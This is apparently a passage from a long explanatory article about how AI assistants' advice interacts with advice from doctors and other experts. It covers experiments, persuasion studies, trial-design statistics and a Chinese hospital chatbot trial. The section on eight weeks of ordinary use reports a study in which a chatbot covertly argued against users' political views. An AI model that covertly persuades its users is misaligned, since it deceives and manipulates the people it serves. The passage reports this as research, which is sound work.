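So far, the surgeon's advice in the patient example has been fixed at 160 days. Liu and Sinchaisri's main theoretical result is that an expert who cares about the client's final decision may change their advice because they anticipate the AI's advice.

Suppose the surgeon believes the right answer is 160 days and knows that the patient's own guess is 100. The surgeon can also predict that the assistant will say 200, perhaps by asking the same chatbot. The patient trusts all three sources equally, so *e* and *a* are both 1. To bring the patient to 160, the surgeon has to say 220 if the patient will not use the assistant, because the patient will average 220 with 100. If the patient will certainly use it, the surgeon has to say 180, because the average of 100, 180 and 200 is 160.

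When the surgeon doesn't know whether the patient will consult the assistant, the best advice lies between these two numbers. With *p* for the probability of consultation and *t* for the assistant's relative trust, *a* / (1 + *e*), the advice that minimizes the expected squared error is:

target + (target − first) / *e* + *D* × (target − assistant)

where *D* = (1 + 1/*e*) × *pt* / [(1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)² + *p*]

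The second term corrects for the patient's first estimate, and the third offsets the assistant. Here are the results for the surgeon:

| Chance that the patient consults the assistant | Surgeon says | Patient's decision without the assistant | Patient's decision with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 220 | 160 | n/a |
| **50%** | 208 | 154 | 169 |
| **100%** | 180 | n/a | 160 |

In the middle row, the surgeon misses the target whatever the patient does. Uncertainty about consultation causes this error, which disappears when consultation is either certain or impossible. The offset is largest when trust in the assistant is moderate, because an assistant with little influence doesn't need much correction, and one that dominates the decision leaves the expert too little influence to correct it.

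The bottom row shows why it matters whether a study holds the expert's advice fixed. With the assistant, the patient settles on 160 days. If the study removes the assistant but keeps the surgeon's advice at 180, the patient settles on 140, so the assistant's marginal influence is 20 days. But without the assistant, the surgeon would have said 220 and the patient would still have settled on 160, so the assistant's total effect is zero.

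In the model, the expert exaggerates freely and the patient never suspects it. Many surgeons would refuse to tell a patient 220 when they believe 160. Liu and Sinchaisri extend the model by adding a penalty for departing from a reference recommendation, such as the expert's honest opinion, and the expert then shifts only part of the way. If the expert can only partly predict the assistant's advice, they offset only the predictable part.

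There is little evidence so far that experts behave like this. In the final part of the game, the researchers themselves made the enterprise AI's advice wrong by the same amount as the personal AI's, but in the opposite direction. The average error was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from an improvement of 15.4 to a worsening of 4.5. The adjustment would have removed all error only if participants had ignored their own forecasts and trusted both AIs equally, which they didn't. It also required knowing the right answer in advance, which a real expert may not know.

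Experts may react to a client's use of AI in less calculated ways. Monash University's *Revealed* describes research in which financial and travel advisers often felt offended when clients sought a second opinion from AI, and were less motivated to work with them afterwards. InvestmentNews' *Advisors risk damaging trust when clients turn to AI for validation* (2026) reports that the researchers, Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira, compared an AI second opinion with one from another human expert. A less motivated adviser might give less thorough advice, which could harm the client even if the assistant's advice was good. *Directional AI Advice*, which a later section covers, reports a more direct test with patients at a Chinese hospital who could use a chatbot before seeing real doctors.

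### Agreement and disagreement

Some experiments do pair an AI with a human professional. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that they had had a scan to screen for lung cancer. Participants then read a radiologist's findings, in most cases alongside an AI's, and chose between a repeat scan in six months and a more advanced scan immediately. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four versions:

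| What participants read | Followed the radiologist | Chose the immediate scan |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist alone: wait** | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| **Radiologist: wait; AI: wait** | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| **Radiologist: wait; AI: scan now** | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| **Radiologist: scan now; AI: wait** | 64.5% | 64.5% |

An AI that agreed with the radiologist had no detectable effect on the share of people who chose the immediate scan, but with about 400 people in each group, an effect of six or seven percentage points in either direction could have gone undetected. An AI that urged more testing raised that share by 15 points. This estimates the AI's marginal influence, because the radiologist's advice was the same with and without the AI.

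The last row is harder to interpret. Madanay and colleagues conclude that radiologists may be penalized for recommending less testing than an AI, but not for recommending more. However, the radiologist-only group was told to wait, and no group heard a radiologist recommend an immediate scan without an AI. If 80% of people would have followed that recommendation, the AI's disagreement lowered the share by about 15 points, the same amount as when the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI. If 65% would have followed it, the AI had no effect. Many participants said they generally prefer to take action in medical situations, so the share who would have followed a radiologist's advice to scan may well be higher than 63%.

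The study also had no group that heard only from the AI and no group that heard from neither adviser, so the results can't show how the two advisers' effects interact. The AI was a diagnostic tool whose findings appeared in the patient's report, along with a reason they differed from the radiologist's. It measured a larger nodule than the radiologist did and put the risk of cancer at 5% to 15% instead of 1% to 2%. Patients who faced a real risk of cancer and had a radiologist who could explain the discrepancy might respond quite differently.

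*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) studied the reverse case, in which people already have an AI's advice and then receive a human's. In the first experiment, 428 online workers judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. For each review, everyone saw an AI's answer, and some also saw the answer of another online worker with no special expertise. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews.

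Seeing a peer's answer reduced how often people went along with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. Lu and colleagues also estimated separate effects for reviews on which the peer agreed and disagreed with the AI. These are their estimates for peers who usually agreed with the AI, converted into the chance that a typical participant gave the AI's answer on a typical review:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
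|---|---|---|
| **No peer** | 87% | 79% |
| **Peer agrees with the AI** | 83% | 71% |
| **Peer disagrees with the AI** | 67% | 55% |

When a peer disagreed with the AI, participants' reliance on the AI fell by 20 points or more. When the peer agreed, reliance did not rise, and it seems to have fallen somewhat when the AI was wrong, possibly because the same participants had seen the two disagree about other reviews and had become warier of both. The peers led people to reject some of the AI's wrong answers but also some of its correct ones, and overall accuracy did not detectably change.

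A second experiment, with 516 people, attributed the same second opinions either to a peer or to another AI. The label made almost no difference. In a third, with 336 people, some participants could request a peer's opinion and the rest never saw one. Those who requested one followed the AI's mistakes less often, in some cases without rejecting more of its correct answers, but only when the peers usually agreed with the AI. People who request a second opinion may differ from people who don't, so this is weaker evidence than the randomized comparisons in the first two experiments.

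Agreement among advisers may matter as well as disagreement. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs on predictions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. When the AIs were nearly unanimous, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, and wide disagreement left people confused. Advice from three AIs led to more accurate decisions than advice from one, but five did no better than three. A patient who has heard the same thing from two doctors and an assistant may therefore respond differently to another opinion than a patient who has heard from only one doctor. The advisers in this study were all AIs, however, and *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of the field, notes that researchers have not sufficiently studied agreement between human and AI advisers.

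### Human and AI clinicians side by side

Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, varied human and AI advice separately. Sixty people played an assistant physician choosing between two illnesses. In each of 52 cases, they learned one symptom, which pointed to the right illness two thirds of the time, and saw diagnoses from one to three clinicians. Some clinicians were human and some were AI, and participants learned that each was also right two thirds of the time. The clinicians sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed, so the researchers could estimate how much weight participants gave to human and to AI advice.

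The weights work differently from those in the surgeon example because the answer is a probability. Evidence that is right two thirds of the time should double the odds of the illness it points to. A weight of 1 means people respond by that much. They respond more if the weight is higher and less if it is lower. Participants gave the symptom a weight of 1.41, human clinicians 1.00 and AI clinicians 0.87. They trusted the evidence they had received themselves more than either kind of colleague, and human colleagues slightly more than AI ones.

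Even if the AI's advice always has the same weight, its marginal influence depends on what else the person has heard. If the symptom and a human clinician both point to appendicitis, the fitted weights imply that a typical participant would put the chance of appendicitis at about 84%, and an AI that agreed would raise it to 91%. If the clinician contradicts the symptom, the participant would put the chance at 57%, and an AI that agreed with the clinician would lower it to 42%. The AI moves the participant about twice as far in the second case and changes the diagnosis.

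A second study, with fifty other people, varied the clinicians' accuracy and showed it on the screen. The weight on the symptom fell to 0.72. People also made far less use of the clinicians' advice and no longer preferred humans, giving human and AI clinicians a weight of 0.30 each. Zhong and colleagues suspect that keeping track of several accuracy figures was too demanding. Whatever the reason, weights from one way of presenting advice may not apply to another. The clinicians were also fictional, so participants saw only a diagnosis and could not ask the human or the AI to explain it.

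An adviser's weight may depend on what the other adviser says, though regression models like these usually assume it doesn't. As Schultze and colleagues recount, Yaniv and Milyavsky found in 2007 that people with several advisers tended to ignore the advice furthest from their own first estimate and average the rest. Suppose a patient who follows this rule first estimates 100 days, hears 180 from a surgeon, and settles halfway, at 140. If an assistant then says 110, the patient discards the surgeon's advice and settles on 105. The assistant has lowered the estimate by 35 days, mostly by leading the patient to disregard the surgeon. The constant weights from the city manager game would predict a drop of only 9 days.

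Rebholz and colleagues, however, reanalysed earlier advice experiments with their regression method and found no evidence that people weigh multiple pieces of advice differently. But an average can hide this kind of selective discarding if people ignore one adviser on some questions and the other adviser on others.

### Does it matter who comes first?

Some patients ask an assistant before they see a doctor and others ask afterwards. *First Impressions (2026)* tested the effect of order with AI summaries and user reviews. The AI summary changed people's ratings more when they read it before the reviews than after, while the reviews had the same influence either way. This suggests that an assistant might influence patients more if they consult it first. But user reviews come from ordinary customers, and a doctor's advice could be much better at changing a first impression.

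Asking a patient for an estimate after each adviser, and crediting each adviser with the change that follows, can make the order of advice seem to matter when it doesn't. With the weights from the city manager game, a patient who starts at 100 days and hears 160 from the surgeon and then 200 from the assistant moves to 131 and then 150, so the assistant appears to add 19 days. If the assistant comes first, the patient moves to 144 and then 150, and the assistant appears to add 44. The assistant's marginal influence is 19 days in both orders, because the patient ends at 150 either way and would have ended at 131 without the assistant. To find a real effect of order, researchers have to compare final decisions between people who heard the advisers in different orders, and include a group that heard only the expert.

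### Real conversations

Most of these experiments showed people a number, a diagnosis or a short report, but *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations (2026)* used live conversations and real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another participant or with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give.

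The human advisers were not experts, and no group talked to both a human and the AI. The experiment therefore could not detect people who would give more only after hearing the same case from both, like the patients in the scan example who needed both advisers to recommend it.

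## What should a randomized trial compare the assistant with?

A randomized trial measures an assistant against whatever the other participants have instead. Those participants are the *comparison group*, and giving them something different can change the result even if the assistant stays the same. In the scan example, suppose that 35% of patients have the scan if they look up their symptoms in their usual way, with a search engine and a health website. Four trials of the same assistant could then produce four different results:

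| What the comparison group has | Scans in the comparison group | Scans with the assistant | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No advice** | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| **Usual sources** | 35% | 40% | +5 points |
| **The doctor instead of the assistant** | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| **The doctor, without the assistant** | 50% | 60% | +10 points |

All of these results are correct, but only the last row gives the assistant's marginal influence on patients who will see a doctor anyway. Several of the largest trials have used one of the other comparisons.

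### Usual sources

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with whatever people already use at home. The researchers wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and severe headache, and gave 1,298 UK adults up to two each. Participants chose a level of care on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had already agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

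Some participants had to consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The comparison group could use any source they normally would. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right level of care about as often as the people with a model, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of around 46%.

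Much of the models' knowledge did not reach the participants' final answers. Each model mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of its conversations, often because the participant had left out a symptom. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and participants had to choose among them. Only a third of the suggestions were correct, and the conditions in participants' final answers were correct only slightly more often.

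Comparing the models' own score of 95% with the 46% that people reach using their usual sources would have led researchers to wrongly predict a huge benefit. Using simulated participants instead of people would also have misled them. When a second AI played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its success on a given scenario did not predict how well real people would do on it.

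The result doesn't show that the models had no influence. No group had to answer without help, so the models and the search engines may both have improved on people's unaided judgment. The result is also dated, because Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 with models from that year, and current models are far more capable. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical tests, but were unsure whether the people using them would do better too.

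### No advice, or advice from another person

The charity experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* had two comparison groups, one with human advice and one with none. Out of a possible £97, people chose to give an average of £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant.

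This result is only limited evidence that the AI had no effect. The reported test implies a 95% interval for the AI's effect on donations, relative to no advice, from about £10 less to £1 more, so the AI could have cut donations by a third without the experiment detecting it. The comparison also mixes the effect of the advice with any effect of stating an amount, because people in the two advice groups stated a provisional amount before their conversation and people in the no-advice group did not.

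Participants rated the AI's advice about 0.9 standard deviations more convincing than the human advice, and rated the AI more trustworthy by a similar margin. One reason this didn't lead to different donations may be that the two kinds of adviser recommended the same thing. When the advice included an amount, it averaged £36.7 from the AI and £35.9 from the humans. A comparison between two advisers who give the same recommendation can show no difference even when both have a large effect, so the trial needed a no-advice group.

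The human advisers were lay people, and nobody heard from both a human and the AI, so the experiment doesn't show what the AI would add to advice from, say, an expert on charities.

### Contests between persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. Over four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with either an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so that the effect of merely talking to a chatbot would not be counted as persuasion.

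On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, the AI moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation. The debaters moved them 8.3 points and the fundraisers 6.9. In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

Even in a contest between an AI and human persuaders, the result depends on how closely the researchers match the two sides. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI normally replied within a second and wrote about 294 words at a time, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) matched the sides less closely in one part,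 where some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate and others had a text conversation with a chatbot that could last more than eight minutes. This comparison might suit a campaign choosing between the two, but it can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of time and conversation.

Even a well-matched contest between an AI and a human doesn't show how much the AI adds for someone who also hears from the human. Suppose a debater has already moved a person by 8.3 points. If the two effects add up, the AI will move that person by another 13. If hearing both is no more persuasive than hearing the AI alone, the AI will add less than 5. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are compatible with either outcome, because each conversation had only one persuader.

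There is some reason to expect the lower figure. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, accurate or not, closely predicted how persuasive it was. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the debaters about three, so someone who talked to both would hear roughly 40, hardly more than from the AI alone. But this is a guess from conversations with single persuaders, and it assumes that the claims caused the persuasion.

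Hackenburg and colleagues say that the wider effect of persuasive AI depends on what persuasion, if any, it displaces. They also note that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A doctor who has treated a patient for years might be much harder for an AI to outperform.

### Crossing the assistant with the expert

The original scan table describes a *two-by-two* trial, in which one coin toss decides whether a participant gets the assistant and a second decides whether they get the expert. Its four groups allow every comparison at the start of this section except the one with usual sources.

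A trial can cross two factors without showing how human and AI influence combine. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) crosses two features of a political campaign's approach to a voter. One is whether the approach comes from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, so no imagined approach involves both.

A two-by-two trial can estimate both the assistant's main effect and its interaction with the doctor, but the interaction is much harder to detect. Suppose each group has 100 patients, so each group's share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The interaction adds and subtracts all four shares, so its standard error is √(5² + 5² + 5² + 5²) = 10 points. The main effect averages the assistant's effects with and without the doctor. This combines the same four shares but divides the result by two, so its standard error is 5 points. Because standard errors shrink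 with the square root of the sample size, estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many patients.

In the scan example, the main effect and the interaction happen to be the same size, at 20 points and −20 points. A trial needs about 160 patients in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the main effect at the usual 5% significance level, and about 640 to have the same chance of detecting the interaction. If the interaction were half as large, the trial would need about 2,600 patients, sixteen times as many as for the main effect.

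Researchers sometimes try to get around this by testing the assistant separately in patients with and without the doctor. Suppose a trial has 50 patients per group and its results match the table exactly. The assistant's effect is statistically significant without the doctor (30 points) but not with the doctor (10 points). This doesn't establish that the doctor weakens the assistant's influence, because the difference between the two effects isn't significant.

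A health service whose patients all have doctors only has to compare the doctor plus the assistant with the doctor alone, so it doesn't need to estimate the interaction. Detecting the 10-point effect takes about 770 patients across those two groups. A four-group trial would need about 1,540 to detect it equally well, because half of them would never see the doctor. It would also have to keep sick people from seeing doctors, which is rarely ethical, so researchers who want all four groups will usually have to use hypothetical cases or low-stakes decisions.

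### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Most of these trials measured the effect of a single session, in which participants had little to do except consider the advice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) followed 3,160 people who used a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

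Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

Friends, news and other sources may have weakened the effect of the covert arguments over the eight weeks, but the two treatments also differ in other ways. The open conversation was certain to be about the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the user to raise it. If only one user in ten did, and the arguments moved those users by 0.34 standard deviations, the average effect would be 0.034 standard deviations even without competition from other sources. The covert arguments may also have been gentler, since the chatbot had to hide what it was doing.

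Timing could also matter, because persuasion fades and some of the covert arguments may have come weeks before the experiment ended. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. To isolate the role of competing sources, an experiment would have to vary those sources while keeping the AI's arguments the same.

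Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from AI, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for topics that users rarely raise. It applies less to a patient who opens a chatbot to ask about a headache, since that patient has chosen the topic and wants advice. The result is also limited because everyone in their experiment had a chatbot. It measures the effect of making a chatbot covertly persuasive, but can't show how much an ordinary one changes people's views.

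### When the assistant changes who sees the expert

Outside a laboratory, an assistant can change whether patients see a doctor at all, as the West Health survey suggests. Comparing only the patients who saw a doctor, those who had the assistant against those who did not, can therefore mislead researchers about what the assistant adds to a doctor's advice. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but the patients who go on to see a doctor in one group may be quite different from those who do in the other.

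Take the first hundred patients behind the scan table, of whom forty would refuse the scan whatever they heard. Without the assistant, all hundred see the doctor and fifty have the scan. With the assistant, sixty have it. Now suppose that twenty of the hundred skip the doctor after using the assistant:

| Who skips the doctor | Scans among all patients with the assistant | Scans among those who also saw the doctor | Apparent effect among those who saw the doctor |
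|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 60% | 60% | +10 points |
| **Twenty who would refuse the scan anyway** | 60% | 75% | +25 points |
| **Twenty who have already decided to have it** | 60% | 50% | 0 points |

The assistant leads to ten extra scans in all three rows. In the second row the effect appears much larger, because the patients who skip the doctor are the ones who were never going to have the scan. In the third row there appears to be no effect, because some of the keenest patients have dropped out of the comparison. A larger trial would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

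Comparing everyone as originally assigned, whether or not they saw a doctor, avoids this bias and measures the assistant's total effect. To measure what the assistant adds when the doctor's contribution is fixed, researchers have to prevent the assistant from affecting whether patients see the doctor. They could recruit patients who have already arrived for an appointment, or offer the assistant only after the doctor has given advice. The second approach also prevents patients from changing the doctor's advice by repeating the assistant's suggestions, but it provides little evidence about patients who ask the assistant first.

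An assistant that gives sound advice can still make decisions worse by discouraging people from seeking more. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of needing a scan. The doctor is always right, but a visit is enough trouble that the patient will go only if it raises the chance of a right decision by at least 30 percentage points. Without an assistant, a visit raises that chance from 50% to 100%, so the patient goes. With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, a visit would add only 20 points, so the patient stays at home and the chance of a right decision is 80%. The patient may be content with this, having saved the trouble of a visit, but a trial that included only people who saw the doctor would miss the drop in correct decisions.

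*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyzes this kind of problem more generally, using a model in which the cost of further information depends on how much uncertainty it removes. In this model, AI advice can reduce the average quality of decisions when there are three possibilities, but not when there are only two, such as needing treatment or not needing it. The paper's example is a patient who may have a mild illness, a severe illness, or a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Advice can leave the patient confident enough to stop investigating, even though further tests would have led to a better choice on average. Two possibilities were enough in the scan example because a doctor's visit often costs about the same however much the patient learns from it.

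### When the comparison group already uses AI

A researcher can withhold the trial's assistant from the comparison group, but can't easily stop people from using another one on their phones. Suppose a trial compares patients who have a doctor and the assistant with patients who have only a doctor, and the assistant raises the share who get a scan from 50% to 60%. If a third of the doctor-only group ask a similar chatbot anyway, and it affects them as much as the assistant affects the others, about 53% of that group will get a scan. The measured effect then falls from 10 percentage points to less than 7, and detecting it would take about 1,700 patients instead of 770.

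Bean and colleagues found limited use of AI in their comparison group, so they interpret their results as the effect of telling people to use a model, rather than the effect of using one. AI summaries in search results were also uncommon when they ran the trial. KFF's polls show that many more people now use AI for health information, so the same instruction to use ordinary sources would produce a different comparison group today. A new trial could therefore find a smaller effect than an old one even if the assistant were just as influential, because more of its influence would reach the comparison group.

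Whether the comparison group's use of other chatbots is a flaw depends on what the trial is for. A health service deciding whether to offer its own assistant should compare it with what patients do now, including using those chatbots. A trial meant to measure how a chatbot affects its users, compared with having no AI at all, needs a comparison group that doesn't use AI, or at least a good record of who did.

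The experts may be using AI too. In a 2026 trial, 70 doctors saw an AI's assessment of a case either before or after making their own. A patient in the "doctor without the assistant" group may therefore get some of the AI's advice secondhand, even if the doctor formed an independent view before seeing the AI's assessment.

Suppose half the doctors in the scan trial consult an AI and pass on its arguments, persuading the patients who would otherwise have followed only the assistant. Those doctors' patients have the scan 60% of the time, with or without an assistant of their own. The rate in the comparison group is then 55%, and the assistant's measured effect is 5 percentage points instead of 10. In practice the effect may shrink less, because doctors don't always make good use of an AI. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance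 than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better at diagnosis.

Researchers can ask the doctors in a trial whether they consulted an AI about each patient, which one they used, and whether they had formed an opinion before consulting it. They can also randomly assign both doctors and patients to use AI or not. That would separate the AI's influence through the doctor from its direct influence on the patient, but it would be another two-by-two trial and would also need a much larger sample to detect the interaction.

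## What happened when patients could use a chatbot before seeing a doctor?

In June 2025, a large public hospital in Sichuan Province, China, began offering a medical chatbot to some patients who booked appointments online. The economists Yuyu Chen, Hongbin Li, Lingsheng Meng, Xinyao Qiu and Qingxu Yang ran the trial for a month and report it in *Directional AI Advice*. Every patient they analyzed saw a real doctor, with or without the chatbot. The main results come from the hospital's records of prescriptions and tests. The trial therefore comes closer than experiments with imaginary scans to measuring what an assistant adds when people also hear from an expert.

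### Two rounds of randomization

The researchers randomized the doctors first. They assigned 117 of the 179 doctors to an "exposed" group, who would see some patients with access to the chatbot, and the other 62 to an "unexposed" group, who would see none. They then randomized the 12,498 online appointments that patients made with exposed doctors. For half of these, the patient received a link to the chatbot right after booking, typically about a day before the visit, and a message from the hospital encouraging them to use it. For the other half, the patient received only the usual confirmation. This produced three groups:

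| Group | Doctor | Link to the chatbot | Completed visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offered** | Exposed | Yes | 5,828 |
| **Not offered** | Exposed | No | 5,838 |
| **Unexposed** | Unexposed | No | 6,010 |

Comparing the first two groups gives the effect of offering the chatbot. The same doctors saw both groups, so differences in how much each doctor prescribes don't bias the comparison.

But doctors might learn from the patients who had used the chatbot. If a doctor heard enough warnings about antibiotics to start prescribing fewer to everyone, prescriptions would fall in both groups, and the comparison would understate the chatbot's effect. This effect on other patients is called a *spillover*. Comparing the "not offered" group with the "unexposed" group can detect it, because neither had the chatbot and only the "not offered" group's doctors also saw patients who did.

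The chatbot doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison by changing which patients saw the doctor. Patients received the link only after booking, and similar shares of each group (about 7% overall) missed their appointments. But the trial leaves out anyone who would have asked a chatbot first and then never booked.

### What the chatbot advised

Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits for which they had a link to it. The researchers could match conversations to 956 of these visits. Those conversations contained 1,192 patient messages, each with a reply. Two thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them. More than 80% of the conversations had only one message and one reply.

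The researchers had another AI model, GPT-4o, classify whether each reply recommended a test or treatment and whether it raised a caution. They call a recommendation without a caution "clean".

| Topic | Patient's messages that mention it | Chatbot's replies that mention it | Chatbot's mentions with a caution | Chatbot's mentions that are clean recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic tests** | 8.5% | 58.2% | 3.3% | 94.5% |
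| **General medication** | 11.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% | 19.1% |
| **Traditional Chinese medicine** | 0.8% | 11.0% | 90.8% | 3.8% |
| **Antibiotics** | 0.1% | 18.2% | 87.6% | 7.8% |

Patients seldom asked about tests or drugs, so the chatbot usually raised them. It encouraged tests and warned about drugs. The 94.5% figure is partly due to the classification rules, which counted a list of tests and their purposes as a recommendation, as well as advice to get a blood count if a fever lasted more than three days.

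Other chatbots show the same tendency. The researchers sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Clean recommendations made up 92% to 99% of the models' mentions of testing and 10% to 56% of their mentions of medication.

The researchers attribute this pattern to developers' fear of liability. A company might be sued over a drug its chatbot recommended, but patients and insurers pay for an unnecessary test. The researchers argue that models that simply reflected the medical evidence would not differ so much about medication. This may be right, but the models could also differ because of their training data or because some are less accurate. Suggesting tests before drugs also makes medical sense, since a chatbot can't examine the patient.

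### The effect of the offer

The *intention-to-treat effect* is the average effect of offering the assistant, whether or not people use it. To estimate it, the researchers compared all the visits in the "offered" group with all the visits in the "not offered" group. They did not drop the patients who ignored the link. These are the results, with effects in percentage points:

| Outcome of the visit | Average in both groups | Effect of the offer | Estimated effect of use |
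|---|---|---|---|
| **Any prescription** | 87% | −4.6 | −27 |
| **Traditional Chinese medicine** | 18% | −2.2 | −13 |
| **Antibiotics** | 13% | −1.5 | −9 |
| **Any diagnostic test** | 23% | +2.7 | +16 |
| **Return visit within two weeks** | 16% | −1.2 | −7 |

The 95% intervals for the offer's effect are −5.8 to −3.4 points for prescriptions and 1.1 to 4.3 points for testing. Both changes are in the direction of the chatbot's advice. The drop in return visits is less certain because its interval includes zero.

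The third column is the relevant one for a hospital considering the same offer to similar patients, because it accounts for the fact that most patients won't use the chatbot.

### From the offer to the chatbot itself

*Take-up*, the share of people offered the chatbot who used it, was 17.1%. The offer's effect is an average over everyone offered the chatbot, including the many who didn't use it, so the effect on users must have been larger.

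Comparing users with non-users would not reveal the chatbot's effect, because users were more often young, male, employed and on their first visit to the hospital during the trial. Doctors prescribed something at 81% of first visits, compared with 87% of all visits, so users would probably have had fewer prescriptions even if the chatbot had no effect.

Random assignment avoids this problem. Imagine a thousand patients who receive the offer and a thousand similar patients who don't. In the first group, 171 use the chatbot. The second group contains about 171 people who would have used it if offered, although nobody knows who they are. The other 829 in each group never use it, so if the offer alone does nothing, their results should be the same. Any difference between the groups must then come from the 171. The first group has 46 fewer patients with a prescription, which is 27% of the 171,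 and 27 more with a test, which is 16%.

In general,

effect of the offer = take-up × effect of use

and so

effect of use = effect of the offer / take-up

The result is the *complier effect*, the average effect of using the assistant among people who use it because someone offered it. Dividing by 0.171 makes the 95% intervals almost six times as wide, so they run from −34 to −19 points for prescriptions and from 7 to 25 points for testing. A trial with 17% take-up needs about 34 times as many patients to match the precision of a trial in which everyone uses the assistant.

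### Does the offer work only through use?

This calculation relies on several assumptions, most of which look safe here. The groups must be alike at the start, and they did not differ significantly in age, sex, occupation or earlier visits. No patient can have used the chatbot only because they weren't offered it, and this was impossible because using it required a link. The offer for one appointment must not affect another visit. This assumption could fail if a patient with two appointments had the link for only one, but an analysis of first visits alone gives similar effects, with prescriptions down 3.7 points and testing up 3.6.

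The weakest assumption is that the offer changes nothing for patients who don't use the chatbot. Patients in the "offered" group also received a message from the hospital. According to Chen's (2025) registered plan, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*, the message prompted them "to learn about their health conditions and prepare in advance". The comparison group received no such prompt. A patient could have ignored the link but still prepared, perhaps by writing down symptoms, searching online or asking a different chatbot.

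Even a small effect of this kind would change the estimates a lot. Suppose the message alone lowered prescriptions by 1 percentage point among non-users. In the imaginary thousand patients, non-users would then account for about 8 of the 46 missing prescriptions. The other 38 would be spread over 171 users, so using the chatbot would lower prescriptions by 22 points instead of 27. If the message also raised testing by 1 point among non-users, using the chatbot would raise testing by 11 points instead of 16.

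The figures for traditional Chinese medicine give some reason to suspect a problem. The chatbot mentioned it in 11% of replies, and so in at most 14% of conversations, yet using the chatbot is estimated to reduce prescriptions for it by 13 percentage points. If those mentions alone caused the drop, they must have prevented a prescription for nearly everyone who read one. General warnings about drugs may also have put patients off traditional remedies, or the true effect may be smaller, since the interval extends to about −5 points. Or the hospital's message may have affected some people who never used the chatbot.

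Decisions moved in the direction of the chatbot's advice, which is evidence that the advice mattered. This doesn't fully justify the assumption, because non-users who turned to another AI would have received much the same advice. A future trial could address this by sending the comparison group the same encouragement to prepare, without a link. The effect of the offer doesn't depend on the assumption, as long as the offer is defined to include the message.

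The comparison group could also use other AI tools, though the researchers expected this to be rare because the hospital serves a mostly rural population and 44% of the patients were farmers. The unexposed doctors, none of whose patients had the trial's chatbot, guessed that 16% of their patients had used AI before the visit, while exposed doctors guessed 25%. The 9-point gap is close to what the trial should have added, since half of the exposed doctors' online patients were offered the chatbot and 17% of those used it. Both guesses could still be too high, but if they are roughly right, the trial understates the difference between using AI and not using it at all.

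### Influence that passes through the expert

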